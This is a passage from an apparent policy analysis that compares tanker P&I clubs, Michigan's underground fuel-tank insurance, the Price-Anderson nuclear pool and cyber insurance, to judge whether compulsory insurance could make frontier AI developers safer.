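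The clubs' record of paying claims is stronger. In 2024 the container ship Dali destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, leading to one of the largest claims they have faced. According to Insurance Business' *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*, a reinsurer at first declined to pay $180m, so the clubs covered the gap until it agreed to pay. The clubs had not needed to ask members for extra money.

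### Why tanker spills fell

Tankers now spill far less oil than they did in the 1970s, even though they carry more. ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* gives the number of spills of at least 7 tonnes and the amount of oil lost in each decade. The last column is the amount of oil lost divided by the number of spills.

| Period | Spills | Oil lost (tonnes) | Average spill (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
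| 1990s | 358 | 1,134,000 | 3,170 |
| 2000s | 181 | 196,000 | 1,080 |
| 2010s | 63 | 164,000 | 2,600 |
| 2020–25 | 43 | 42,000 | 980 |

The loss of the Sanchi off Shanghai in 2018 caused about 70% of tanker spillage in the 2010s. Our World in Data's *Track oil spills from tankers since the 1970s* notes that the figures from ITOPF, a non-profit that represents most tanker owners, leave out spills from pipelines and oil platforms, and fuel spilled by other kinds of ship.

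Seatrade Maritime reports an earlier fall in tanker spills, from more than 300,000 tonnes a year in the 1970s to about a third of that in the 1980s, as new rules on safety and pollution took effect. Spillage then stayed at roughly the same level until the 2000s. Tanker owners had to carry insurance under the earlier treaty too, so compulsory cover alone can't explain why spillage stopped falling for a decade and then dropped by more than 80%.

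Double hulls are an obvious alternative explanation. After the Exxon Valdez spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress required tankers to have a second hull inside the first. According to the National Academies, the law would bar single-hulled tankers of 5,000 gross tons or more from American waters after 2010, with some exceptions for ships with a double bottom or double sides.

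A double hull reduces the amount of oil that escapes when a ship runs aground, and sometimes keeps all of it in, though the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council points out that it does not prevent the grounding itself. Double hulls should therefore make spills both smaller and less frequent. Between the 1990s and the 2000s, the number of spills halved and the average spill shrank by two-thirds. But ten accidents caused about three-quarters of the spillage in each decade, so the average depends heavily on a few ships.

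Double hulls can't explain all of the improvement. Spillage in American waters fell between 1991 and 1995, when owners had only begun to replace single-hulled ships. A committee of the National Academies attributed that fall to several causes, including greater awareness among shipowners and operators. Stricter hull surveys also began for large, old tankers in 1993.

Insurers probably contributed to some of the fall in spills, since club surveys and the threat of higher premiums encourage safer shipping, as the rules do, but the spill figures can't show how much. Spills fell a long way under a system that combined compulsory insurance with detailed rules on how to build and inspect ships, so the figures are poor evidence for relying on insurance alone.

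### The shadow fleet

Tankers that carry sanctioned oil, such as Russian and Iranian crude, are often called the shadow fleet. Many are old, their owners are hard to identify, and they change flags often. Sanctions restrict what the established clubs can cover, so the owners turn to obscure insurers that may be unable to pay for a large spill. Western governments have blacklisted hundreds of these tankers.

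The convention gives its members little power to stop them. A government decides for itself whether to accept the insurance of a ship under its flag, and other members must treat its certificate as equal to their own. If they doubt that the insurer can pay, they may ask for a consultation. Members must check ships that use their ports or terminals, but this duty does not cover tankers that only sail past, so a tanker can threaten the beaches of a country that never gets to inspect its papers.

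If the insurer could not pay, victims could still claim from the international fund. The oil companies that finance the fund would then pay for a risk that the tanker's owner had avoided insuring properly. American guaranty funds similarly spread the cost of failed insurers.

It is hard to say how many tankers have doubtful cover. The International Group's 90% share in December 2025 leaves about a tenth of the world's tonnage outside the Group. That tenth is a rough measure of how much shipping falls outside the clubs' scrutiny, but it is not an estimate of the shadow fleet because it includes ships of every kind, some with sound insurers.

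The fleet has not yet caused a clear rise in recorded spills. Six tankers spilled at least 7 tonnes each in 2025, losing about 4,000 tonnes of oil in total, compared with about 10,000 tonnes in 2024. ITOPF (2026) puts the average for the 2020s at seven spills of this size a year, up from 6.3 in the 2010s. At the earlier rate there would have been about 38 spills in six years instead of 43, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The figures also exclude spills caused by acts of war, which are a particular danger for ships carrying sanctioned oil. Low spill totals over a few years are also weak evidence that a doubtful insurer could pay for a spill as costly as the Exxon Valdez.

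An AI developer could look for the same kind of gap. If countries agreed to recognise one another's insurance certificates, a developer might get its certificate from whichever government checked insurers least carefully. Customers elsewhere could then use the model over the internet, with no equivalent of a port where officials could check the certificate.

### Fuel tanks and flat-fee state funds

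American petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can corrode and leak into drinking water. Federal rules of 1988 required most tank owners to have at least $1m of cover for each leak (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*). Cleaning up a large leak can cost more than a small station will ever earn, so many owners could not have paid for one without insurance.

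Private cover was scarce and expensive in the 1980s, and station owners protested that the rule would close them down. Many states responded by setting up public funds that met the federal requirement. An owner typically paid $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new fibreglass or rusting steel, and a tax of about 1 cent a gallon on motor fuel supplied most of the funds' money.

The funds could refuse to pay owners who broke federal safety standards, but they rarely did. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that owners and state legislators saw the payments as an entitlement, and that withholding money would delay the clean-up.

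Private insurers charged very different prices for different tanks. Yin and colleagues report what three insurers asked in 1997 to cover a typical station with three tanks:

| Tanks | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, reinforced fibreglass | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 |
| 1991, coated steel | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,320 |
| 1985, bare steel with corrosion protection | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 |
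| 1975, bare steel without it | Refused | $3,800 | $5,610 |

Another insurer, Zurich, added 10% to 20% to the premium after a leak. At its 2004 prices, a double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one but would save more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, discounted at 5% a year. An owner covered by a flat-fee fund had no such reason to pay for the better tank.

### Michigan's switch to private insurance

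Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds in 1988 and 1989. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan would have needed another $234m, and the public opposed a higher tax, so its legislature closed the fund to new claims. From July 1995, Michigan's tank owners had to find private insurance.

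Yin and colleagues used this difference to test whether risk-based premiums reduce leaks. They had records from 1990 to 2003 for about 236,000 tanks, including tanks that owners had since removed. They compared the drop in Michigan's leak rate with the drop in the two states that kept their funds, and left out 1995 because Michigan changed systems halfway through that year.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall | Fall as a percentage |
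|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Across Michigan's 26,000 or so sites, that is roughly 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. The average clean-up cost $125,000, so Michigan saved about $400m.

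In most studies of insurance, careful owners may prefer one kind of insurer and careless owners another, as probably happened with New England's factory mutuals. The design avoids this problem because the state funds were so heavily subsidised that nearly every owner used one where it was available, and no owner in Michigan could use one afterwards.

In the study, about half of Michigan's larger fall in the leak rate came from sites that stayed open throughout. Their leak rate fell by 4.57 per 100, compared with 2.55 in Illinois. The average number of tanks over 20 years old at these sites stayed level in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois. The other half came from sites that closed. The share of sites still operating fell by almost the same amount in both states, but Michigan's most leak-prone sites shut down sooner.

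### How far to trust the estimate

Michigan began with more leaks and older tanks than its neighbours, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at 3.51 per 100 sites instead of 2.56. On that basis, the change to private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks over eight years, or about 1,600 using Indiana's percentage. On either estimate, private insurance still reduced leaks, but the benefit is around half the headline figure.

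Only Michigan changed its system, so anything else that happened there after 1995 could account for part of the difference. The study's margins of error allow for mistakes in recording leaks, but not for the effects of other events in the state. Yin and colleagues call for others to repeat the test, and they name nine more states that closed their funds between 1996 and 2007.

Owners with private insurance also had more reason to hide a leak, because reporting it raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt that many hid leaks. Owners who failed to report a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and losing their cover, and state inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's sites each year. A site with a hidden leak was also hard to sell. These are good reasons to expect honest reporting, but there is no hard data on unreported leaks. AI incidents could be much easier to hide than fuel leaks.

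The study compares private insurance with a subsidised public fund, whereas sceptics of regulation by insurance ask for a comparison with no insurance. Owners without insurance might also have replaced old tanks, although Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that the threat of a fine after a leak does too little to influence small firms.

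Michigan's changes made insurance more expensive on average, tied its price to risk, and let insurers turn owners away. These changes happened at once, so the study can't separate their effects or show that risk-based prices would have worked as well without refusals.

### Why compulsory cover was not enough

After 1995, tank owners in Michigan and Illinois had the same legal duty to carry cover, and almost all complied, but leaks fell further in the state where the price of cover depended on the tank. The tanker convention is closer to the Illinois arrangement than it first appears, because it requires a fixed amount of insurance for each size of ship and leaves prices and inspections to the insurer. The clubs choose to survey old ships, but an obscure insurer covering the shadow fleet can skip the survey, and a government can still certify the ship.

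Michigan's insurers gave owners a small financial reason to replace old tanks. At Zurich's 2004 prices, a station with three 25-year-old tanks saved about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early. Yin and colleagues estimate that spending the money a year early cost the owner about $2,700. If competition had cut all premiums by a fifth, the saving would have been less than the cost. If it had cut them by half, even tanks more than 35 years old would not have been worth replacing early.

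The 1997 prices also show how one insurer can weaken the incentive that others provide. A station with bare steel tanks from 1985 could save $2,150 a year by upgrading to the newest system if it stayed with Insurer A, but only $675 with Insurer B. Insurer B was also the cheapest for the old tanks, so an owner who didn't want to upgrade had a reason to choose it. Insurer A refused to cover the station with the worst tanks, but the other two insurers would.

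In Illinois, where the flat-fee fund gave owners little reason to upgrade their tanks early, the number of operating sites dropped sharply in 1999, just after the federal deadline for upgrades passed. Michigan had no such drop, because most of its owners had already upgraded or closed. Insurance seems to have made Michigan's owners act sooner. The deadline did not depend on the price of insurance, so it also applied to owners whose insurance gave them no reason to act.

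Michigan's leak rate began to improve relative to Illinois's in 1996, although American liability insurance was in a long soft period. Despite competition, insurers' prices for old and new tanks still differed greatly in 1997. One likely reason is that insurers based prices on facts that were easy to check and hard to dispute, such as a tank's age, material and number of walls. Underwriters could keep using these facts without having the station inspected. Nobody has yet found a comparably simple set of facts that predicts whether an AI model will cause a disaster.

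## Nuclear power: compulsory cover from a single pool

Federal law requires owners of American nuclear power stations to buy liability cover, and a single pool of insurers sells it. An owner who dislikes the pool's terms can't try another insurer, as a petrol station owner in Michigan could. No rival can win customers by undercutting the pool or skipping its inspections. Nuclear power is therefore a useful test of what compulsory insurance does when insurers don't compete.

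### The bargain of 1957

In the 1950s, electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear power stations without affordable liability cover, according to Trout's 2025 paper. A bad accident could cost more than any of them owned, and insurers would cover only $60m. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to ensure there was money for victims and to bring private companies into nuclear power.

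According to *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981), the government originally added $500m of cover at low rates, and a reactor's owner could not be liable for more than the total of $560m. Congress chose that amount partly so that paying it would not disturb the federal budget.

The act channels claims to the operator's cover, whoever else contributed to the accident. Victims don't have to work out whether the operator, the builder or a supplier of parts was at fault, and insurers avoid covering the same accident through several companies' policies. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, but victims are still protected because a dedicated policy covers the loss. Insurers have also been filing exclusions for AI, but there is no dedicated policy to cover the losses they exclude.

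### Who would pay today

The NRC's July 2025 fact sheet, *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, gives the current amounts. The law now runs until the end of 2065.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | The pool | $500m |
| Retrospective premiums | All operators, up to about $158m per reactor | About $15bn |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that this may not be enough | All operators, up to about $7.9m per reactor | About $750m |
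| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide further help | Not fixed |

A retrospective premium is one that operators pay only after an accident. Suppose an accident causes $5bn of harm. The pool pays $500m, and the operators of the 95 reactors in the scheme share the other $4.5bn, at about $47m per reactor. The operator that caused the accident pays the same $47m per reactor as everyone else.

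This gives operators a strong reason to care about one another's plants. A company with ten reactors could owe almost $1.7bn for an accident at another company's plant. But a careless operator with one reactor would never owe more than about $166m, even if the harm reached $100bn. Like the shipowners' clubs, the scheme needs inspections because sharing losses weakens each member's own incentive to prevent them.

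It also depends on operators having the money when the deferred premiums fall due. An operator that had just lost a reactor might struggle to pay its share, although the others would still owe theirs. Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that deferring premiums created "only the illusion of coverage", and that the industry should set up its own insurer if commercial insurers would not sell enough cover.

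The law updates the amounts better than the tanker convention does. Regulators must adjust retrospective premiums for inflation every five years, and the maximum premium rose by almost 25% in 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary-Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023). In the insurance layer, operators must carry the most that private insurers offer. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023) explains that the legal requirement therefore rose when the pool raised its maximum from $450m to $500m in January 2024. This rule never requires cover that nobody sells, but it also lets the pool decide how much insurance operators must carry. Trout notes that after inflation the pool's maximum is not substantially higher than it was in 1957.

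### A pool without competitors

The pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), is a joint underwriting association, in which many insurers each take a share of every policy. According to the timeline in ANI's *About Us*, the pool sold its first policies before the first American commercial nuclear plant opened, so it began with no claims history.

ANI's engineers inspect the plants it insures and share their reports and recommendations with the operators. The inspections produce an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's basic premium. An operator that dislikes the surcharge can't switch to another insurer, so the engineers can rate plants strictly without losing ANI customers.

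Citing a 2022 thesis by John Gudgel, Trout reports that the factor correlates with the NRC's reports on plants and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, but he doesn't say how strongly. The correlation with the NRC's reports could simply mean that ANI's engineers read them. The correlation with INPO's index is more informative because INPO usually keeps the index private. These correlations suggest that ANI can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, which no one has shown AI insurers can do, but they don't show that the surcharge made any plant safer.

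The surcharge is unlikely to have done much by itself, because the premium is so small. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1m in 2025, so even a 50% surcharge would add only about $550,000 a year. Premiums were small in the past too. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, put the average premium per reactor at $380,000 a year. The owners of one older plant, Connecticut Yankee, planned to spend more than $94m on its safety systems between 1980 and 1983. Premiums for different reactors ranged from $273,000 to $750,000, but much of that difference reflected the reactor's size and how many people and buildings were nearby, which an operator could hardly change.

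ANI's engineers may have more influence through their advice, or because a plant needs the pool's cover. *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), the broker WTW's interview with one of ANI's engineering directors, introduces insurers' engineering reviews as something that "quietly determines whether projects move forward". A broker has reason to stress the importance of insurance, but a single seller of compulsory cover clearly could stop a project by refusing to insure it, because the owner couldn't go to another insurer as the owners of dangerous mills and ships did.

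A monopoly insurer can overcharge, and nobody can compare its judgement with a rival's. ANI has limited overcharging by returning money. In 1981 it refunded any money set aside for claims that was still unused after ten years. But with interest rates above 11%, a dollar to be refunded in ten years was worth only 34 cents.

### Three Mile Island and the operators' mutual

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pools' adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The pools eventually paid about $71m in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140m available, so the operators did not have to pay retrospective premiums. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

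The damage to the plant cost far more. Chernick and colleagues expected the property insurers to pay their full limit of $300m, and used $1bn as the likely cost of decontaminating the reactor. The NRC was concerned that an operator might be unable to pay for such a clean-up, and now requires at least $1.06bn of property insurance at each site.

Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the operators, sells this cover. NEIL has its own loss-prevention engineers and can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium if it runs short of money, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*. It has never made such a demand. Members must have a good credit rating or put up collateral, which partly answers Reitze and Rowe's worry about promises to pay later.

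Nuclear operators, like New England's mill owners, stand to lose their own buildings. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost more than ten times what outsiders received in compensation, so an operator would have had good reason to avoid the accident even if it owed outsiders nothing.

### Did insurers predict the accident?

Trout presents nuclear power as a case in which insurers judged the risk of a rare disaster better than the government did. He cites the study by Chernick and colleagues, which inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

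Chernick and colleagues worked backwards from the premium. In simplified notation, their formula is:

p = R × (1 − N) × F / (S × A)

Here p is the yearly chance of a major accident, R is the premium, and N is the share of the premium spent on expenses. F is the share of claims costs that comes from major accidents, and S is the insurer's average cost for such an accident. A adjusts for everything else, including investment income, refunds and any extra charge for bearing risk. For ANI's liability cover, one set of their figures was R = $380,000, N = 30%, F = 99% and S = $92.5m. If A is 1, p is about 0.0028, or 1 in 350. Other assumptions, and the prices of property cover, gave results from 1 in 750 to 1 in 200. Their final estimate was about 1 in 400.

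This is weak evidence of foresight because the premiums date from 1981, two years after the accident. By the study's count, American reactors of the standard type had by then run for 517 reactor-years, or 416 excluding the small early ones, with one such accident. An insurer could have reached 1 in 400 by dividing the one accident by the years of operation.

The two estimates also describe different events. The insurers' figure covers accidents that led to large liability or property claims, which can happen without a core melt. Chernick and colleagues listed this difference as one possible reason for the gap between the estimates, along with errors in the official study and in their own formula.

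Wood has better evidence, because he used premiums from before the accident. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner, analysed the price of liability cover for a licensing hearing on Three Mile Island. Insurers charged $32,500 for the first $1m of cover, and the rate fell in steps to $1,000 per $1m for cover between $40m and $95m. About 58% of the premium was available for claims. These prices imply that a loss the size of Three Mile Island's, which Wood put at $25m, should happen about once in 1,060 reactor-years. The accident happened after about 500 reactor-years, whereas the official study implied one such loss in 33,000.

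The chance of such an accident within 500 reactor-years would have been only 1.5% if the official figure had been right, and about 38% if the insurers' figure had been. One accident can't establish the true rate, but it is strong evidence against the official estimate and consistent with the insurers'.

Trout says that a 1992 government review confirmed that the insurers had been more accurate. The review, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), doesn't mention insurers. NRC staff estimated how likely each recorded malfunction had been to lead to core damage, then added up the estimates for each year. The total fell sharply after the 1970s, but the staff trusted this trend much more than the totals themselves, which they said had "large uncertainties". Three Mile Island accounted for nearly all of the 1979 total, so the review is not independent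 evidence that the insurers had been right about such accidents.

### A forecast or a charge for uncertainty

Even the 1973 premiums may be a poor guide to what insurers believed. Wood reports that, according to the pools' general manager, no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1m of cover. With 58% of the premium available for claims, that minimum implies a chance of about 1 in 1,700. An insurer that privately agreed with the official study would still have charged that minimum. The rate behind the 1-in-1,060 figure was about $1,600 per $1m, not far above it.

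Chernick and colleagues thought that insurers had little need to charge extra for bearing the risk, because foreign reinsurers took half of it and no company in their sample of ANI's members appeared to risk more than 10% of a year's profits. They set the extra charge at zero, while admitting that its true size was unknown. The official core-melt estimate implied a premium of only about $12,700 a year, a thirtieth of the real one, so the extra charge would have had to make up nearly all of the real premium to explain the whole gap.

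Today's premium looks even less like a forecast of losses. If 70% of the $1.1m is available for claims, as in 1981, the premium implies a $500m loss about once in 650 reactor-years. With 94 reactors operating, that would mean one such loss every seven years, but the United States has had no comparable accident since 1979. Refunds reduce the real price, but it would still be a mistake to treat the premium as the pool's estimate of the risk.

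Insurers commonly charge more when they can't tell how large a risk is, and Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests that this helps them avoid the winner's curse. The extra charge may also help keep insurers solvent and discourage reckless entry. But safety work usually earns a discount only on the part of the premium that varies with the risk. If a developer paid $300m for AI cover, and $250m of that was a charge for uncertainty that testing couldn't reduce, halving the risk would save it only $25m.

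### Who made reactors safer

The pool had insured reactors for more than 20 years before Three Mile Island. The biggest changes after the accident were in regulation and in how the industry supervised itself. The 1992 review describes new NRC rules on equipment, control rooms, emergency procedures and training. For example, changes to the backup system that supplies cooling water made it 5 to 100 times more reliable. The NRC also began keeping a list of badly run plants that needed closer attention.

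INPO, which the industry founded after the accident, evaluates plants and spreads good practice. It studied why reactors shut down unexpectedly and recommended ways to prevent these shutdowns. By 1990 the average reactor had about 1.6 unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, close to the industry's target of 1.5. Wolak and Taylor, who compare the regulation of nuclear and financial risk, give INPO's monitoring and incentives much of the credit for the nuclear industry's record.

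NRC staff concluded that nobody could measure how much of the improvement came from the NRC, INPO or the operators, and they left insurers off the list. The omission doesn't prove that insurers contributed nothing, because a regulator explaining its own achievements had little reason to look for their contribution. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) describes the system as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies, which makes their effects hard to separate.

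Insurance does give INPO some of its power. Trout's 2024 paper notes that NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, and an operator needs NEIL's cover to meet the NRC's rules. INPO can also bypass a company's managers and take its concerns to the board and the NRC. In one case it sent both of them warnings that the company had ignored, which led to the dismissal of two top executives. This pressure worked partly because INPO could alert a regulator.

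That regulator may now be getting weaker. According to the Columbia University Center on Global Energy Policy's (2026) summary of a private meeting held that February, undermining the NRC's independence, or appearing to, could reduce public confidence in nuclear power. If the NRC becomes less strict, that will test whether ANI and NEIL can maintain their own standards without a strict regulator.

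### The liability cap

The strongest economic objection to the Price-Anderson Act is that its liability cap makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. If an accident caused $100bn of harm, insurers and operators would pay about $16bn, and victims would bear the rest unless Congress helped them. Operators pay no premium for this protection, so the cap works as a subsidy that grows with the size of the possible accident.

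Wood argued that the original law rested on the beliefs that insurers exaggerated the danger and that operators would be just as careful however limited their liability. Three Mile Island made the first belief hard to defend, and he doubted the second. He also thought the $560m limit was clearly too low by 1981, because more people lived near reactors, the reactors were bigger, and inflation had eroded the limit. Society could easily have spread a somewhat larger loss, so the benefit of more cover would have exceeded its cost.

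The amounts of cover have grown greatly since, but they still look small beside a worst case. The 1975 study estimated that the rarest accidents could cause up to $14bn of property damage in the prices of the time, 3,300 early deaths and 45,000 early illnesses. Prices have since risen several-fold.

The usual defence of the cap is that bankruptcy would limit an operator's liability anyway. A small electricity company could never pay $16bn, so victims are better off with a shared fund than with an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company. This is a good argument for compulsory cover, but it supports the cap only if operators would otherwise leave the industry or insurers would refuse to sell cover, as both did in the 1950s.

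### Applying the model to AI

Trout's 2024 paper argues that frontier developers should face similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap and regardless of fault, and would have to carry insurance. Several later plans for compulsory AI cover borrow from this model.

Trout's argument for a single pool answers Abraham and Schwarcz's objection that an insurer's rivals share the benefit of its spending on safety. He expects AI catastrophes to be too large for any insurer to cover alone, so insurers would have to pool their capacity. The pool would keep the benefits of its safety research and of lobbying for stricter rules, and developers who disliked its advice could not switch to a rival. He suggests regulating the pool's prices or encouraging developers to form a mutual, and says insurance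 should not replace regulation.

He is less convincing on the cap. He writes that a cap far above, say, $200bn would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. But one purpose of an insurance requirement is to get developers to release fewer dangerous models.

The money would also be harder to raise. ANI's policy pays $500m, and the nuclear scheme depends on the operators of 95 reactors for most of the rest. Even if an AI pool could sell $20bn of cover, five developers would have to promise $36bn each to reach $200bn. A disaster that turned the public or governments against AI could damage all five businesses just as those promises fell due. Nuclear operators face a similar danger, but each would owe much less.

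Reddy, in an online essay, accepts much of the nuclear comparison but points to differences in the technology. When a reactor fails, the harm can be clearly traced to the failure. If an AI model helped somebody make a biological weapon, the harm would come several steps later and depend on other people's decisions. A court might not hold the developer responsible, in which case its insurer would owe nothing. Reddy suggests transparency requirements that would make it possible to reconstruct what happened, and legal presumptions that would make causation easier to prove.

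Reddy adds that nuclear insurers could learn from past incidents and fairly stable reactor designs, while AI changes quickly and has no record of catastrophes. The lack of a record may matter less than Reddy suggests, since ANI's members began selling cover without one, but they limited that cover to $60m and relied on the government for more than eight times as much. The pace of change is the more serious difficulty, because a developer may replace its model before the first annual policy expires, whereas ANI's engineers can return to the same reactor year after year.

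## Cyber insurance: security controls in hard and soft markets

Cyber insurers already cover a risk that changes quickly, because attackers adapt to their targets' defences. They pay the costs of data breaches, ransomware (in which attackers lock a company's files and demand money to release them) and other attacks. They have also gone through a hard market and a soft one since 2020, which gives some evidence of how insurers' safety requirements change when prices fall.

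### What the government hoped for in 2012

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. People who learned that their data had been stolen could then sue, and insurers began selling cover for the legal costs. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which the average breached company spent $1.07m on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. Schwarcz co-wrote the 2022 case against regulation by insurance with Abraham, and Wolff is a professor of cybersecurity policy.

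In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials thought insurers would make companies improve their security in return for cover or a lower premium. They expected insurers to learn from claims which measures worked and to update their requirements at each yearly renewal, whereas a new government rule could take years. Supporters of an insurance requirement for AI developers now make much the same argument.

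### How underwriters assess a company's security

A company that wants cyber insurance usually fills in a long questionnaire. One standard question is whether the company uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company can use MFA but forget to turn it on for some old accounts, or encrypt its data badly. Because insurers learn so little from the answers, most base the price on the company's revenue and industry. A company that improves its security may therefore pay the same premium, like the developer with the flat premium in the worked example.

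A proper technical assessment would cost too much for many customers. At the rates Trout gives for cyber insurance, a policy with a $1m limit costs between $500 and $5,000 a year, which would not pay for much expert testing. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives competition as another reason many insurers stick to questionnaires, since brokers and customers dislike anything more intrusive.

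Trout replies that underwriting has improved. Insurers now continuously scan their customers' systems for weaknesses, partly with information from the large cloud companies. This improves on a yearly form, but an outside scan is better at finding an unprotected server than at showing whether staff have ever tested their backups.

### Prices and losses from 2017 to 2026

Trout reports that American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4% in 2017 and that premiums stayed stable until 2019. Ransomware claims then rose sharply, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Prices worldwide have fallen every quarter since mid-2023.

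The later loss ratios in the table come from AM Best's *2024 Pricing Cuts in U.S. Cyber Generated First-Ever Reduction in Direct Premiums* and Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). The price changes for 2025 and 2026 are Marsh's worldwide averages, taken from TechTarget's *What CIOs need to know about cyber risk insurance issues*, Cash.Online's *Prämienrückgang in der Industrieversicherung setzt sich fort*, the Polish article *Ceny ubezpieczeń na świecie spadły o 6% w drugim kwartale 2026 roku* (2026) and Hemenway (2026), *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*.

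| Period | American loss ratio | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–19 | 32.4% in 2017 | Stable |
| 2020–21 | Above 50% | Doubled or tripled for many customers |
| 2024 | Below 50% | Falling |
| 2025 | 53% | 6% to 7% lower than a year earlier |
| January to September 2026 | Not yet known | 4% to 5% lower than a year earlier |

A company that renewed its policy in the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 and got the average reduction each time would have paid about 10% less than in 2024. American prices began to fall later, in the second quarter of 2024 by AM Best's count or in the fourth according to Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally*. They had stopped falling by the third quarter of 2026.

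A price cut raises the loss ratio even if customers are as secure as before. If claims stay the same and prices fall by 5%, a loss ratio of 50% becomes 52.6%. The rise to 53% in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that companies became careless. However, the final cost of that year's policies may be higher, because third-party lawsuits against insured companies are increasing and take longer to settle than the companies' own losses.

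Prices can also keep falling while attacks increase. Cyber prices in Asia fell by 6% in the third quarter of 2026. According to The Business Times' *Singapore firms snap up cyber insurance, but coverage gaps persist* (2026), monthly reported incidents in Singapore since September were three times the January to August average. Only September fell in the third quarter, so insurers had little time to react.

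### Whether the controls reduced claims

Between 2020 and 2022, insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, encryption, incident response plans, tighter control of administrators' accounts, and software that protects individual computers. Snape (2025) reports in *Why this soft market could be the most dangerous yet for cyber* that these requirements markedly improved companies' security and reduced many insurers' loss ratios.

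The second claim is hard to assess because prices also rose, as they did at Lloyd's after its 2018 review. Doubling prices would halve a loss ratio with no change in claims, while controls that cut claims by a fifth would lower it by only a fifth.

Other figures are mixed. In Snape's *Cyber insurers warn AI risks outpacing market pricing*, insurers report more incidents but a lower average cost for each one, partly because companies have better basic security and contain attacks faster. National Law Review's *The Tightening Gate* cites an estimate that 28% of ransomware victims paid in 2025, a record low. Good backups helped by letting victims restore their files without paying, but so did law enforcement and a growing reluctance to pay. American insurers reported nearly 50,000 claims in 2024, almost 40% more than the year before.

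None of these figures compares similar companies with and without a particular control, as Yin and colleagues compared fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois. Insurers could make that comparison with their own claims if their records were complete. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that the lawyers insurers provide after an attack sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards the company had, because people suing the company could use it in court. There are also few companies left without MFA to compare with the rest. *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 90% to 100% of companies using Marsh's application tool say they have MFA.

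Insurers are probably partly responsible for that figure. A survey by the software company Kaseya found that legal or insurance requirements prompted security spending as often as attacks did (Hinton 2026, *The Control Cyber Insurers Expect Is The One IT Teams Find Hardest*). The survey doesn't show how much of this spending was due to insurers rather than regulators.

### What happened to the requirements as prices fell

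Most reports from 2026 suggest that insurers did not begin waiving these requirements after 2023, although we would expect them to have done so if competition loosens scrutiny. The National Law Review article, published in September 2026, says that the overwhelming majority of cyber insurers still require some combination of MFA, protected backups and other controls. Some want dated records showing that the company has restored its files from a backup. Rosanes (2026), in *Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions*, describes underwriters asking for documents where they once relied on questionnaires. In October, Hemenway reported that underwriters were looking closely at cyber risks linked to AI, suppliers, privacy and ransomware.

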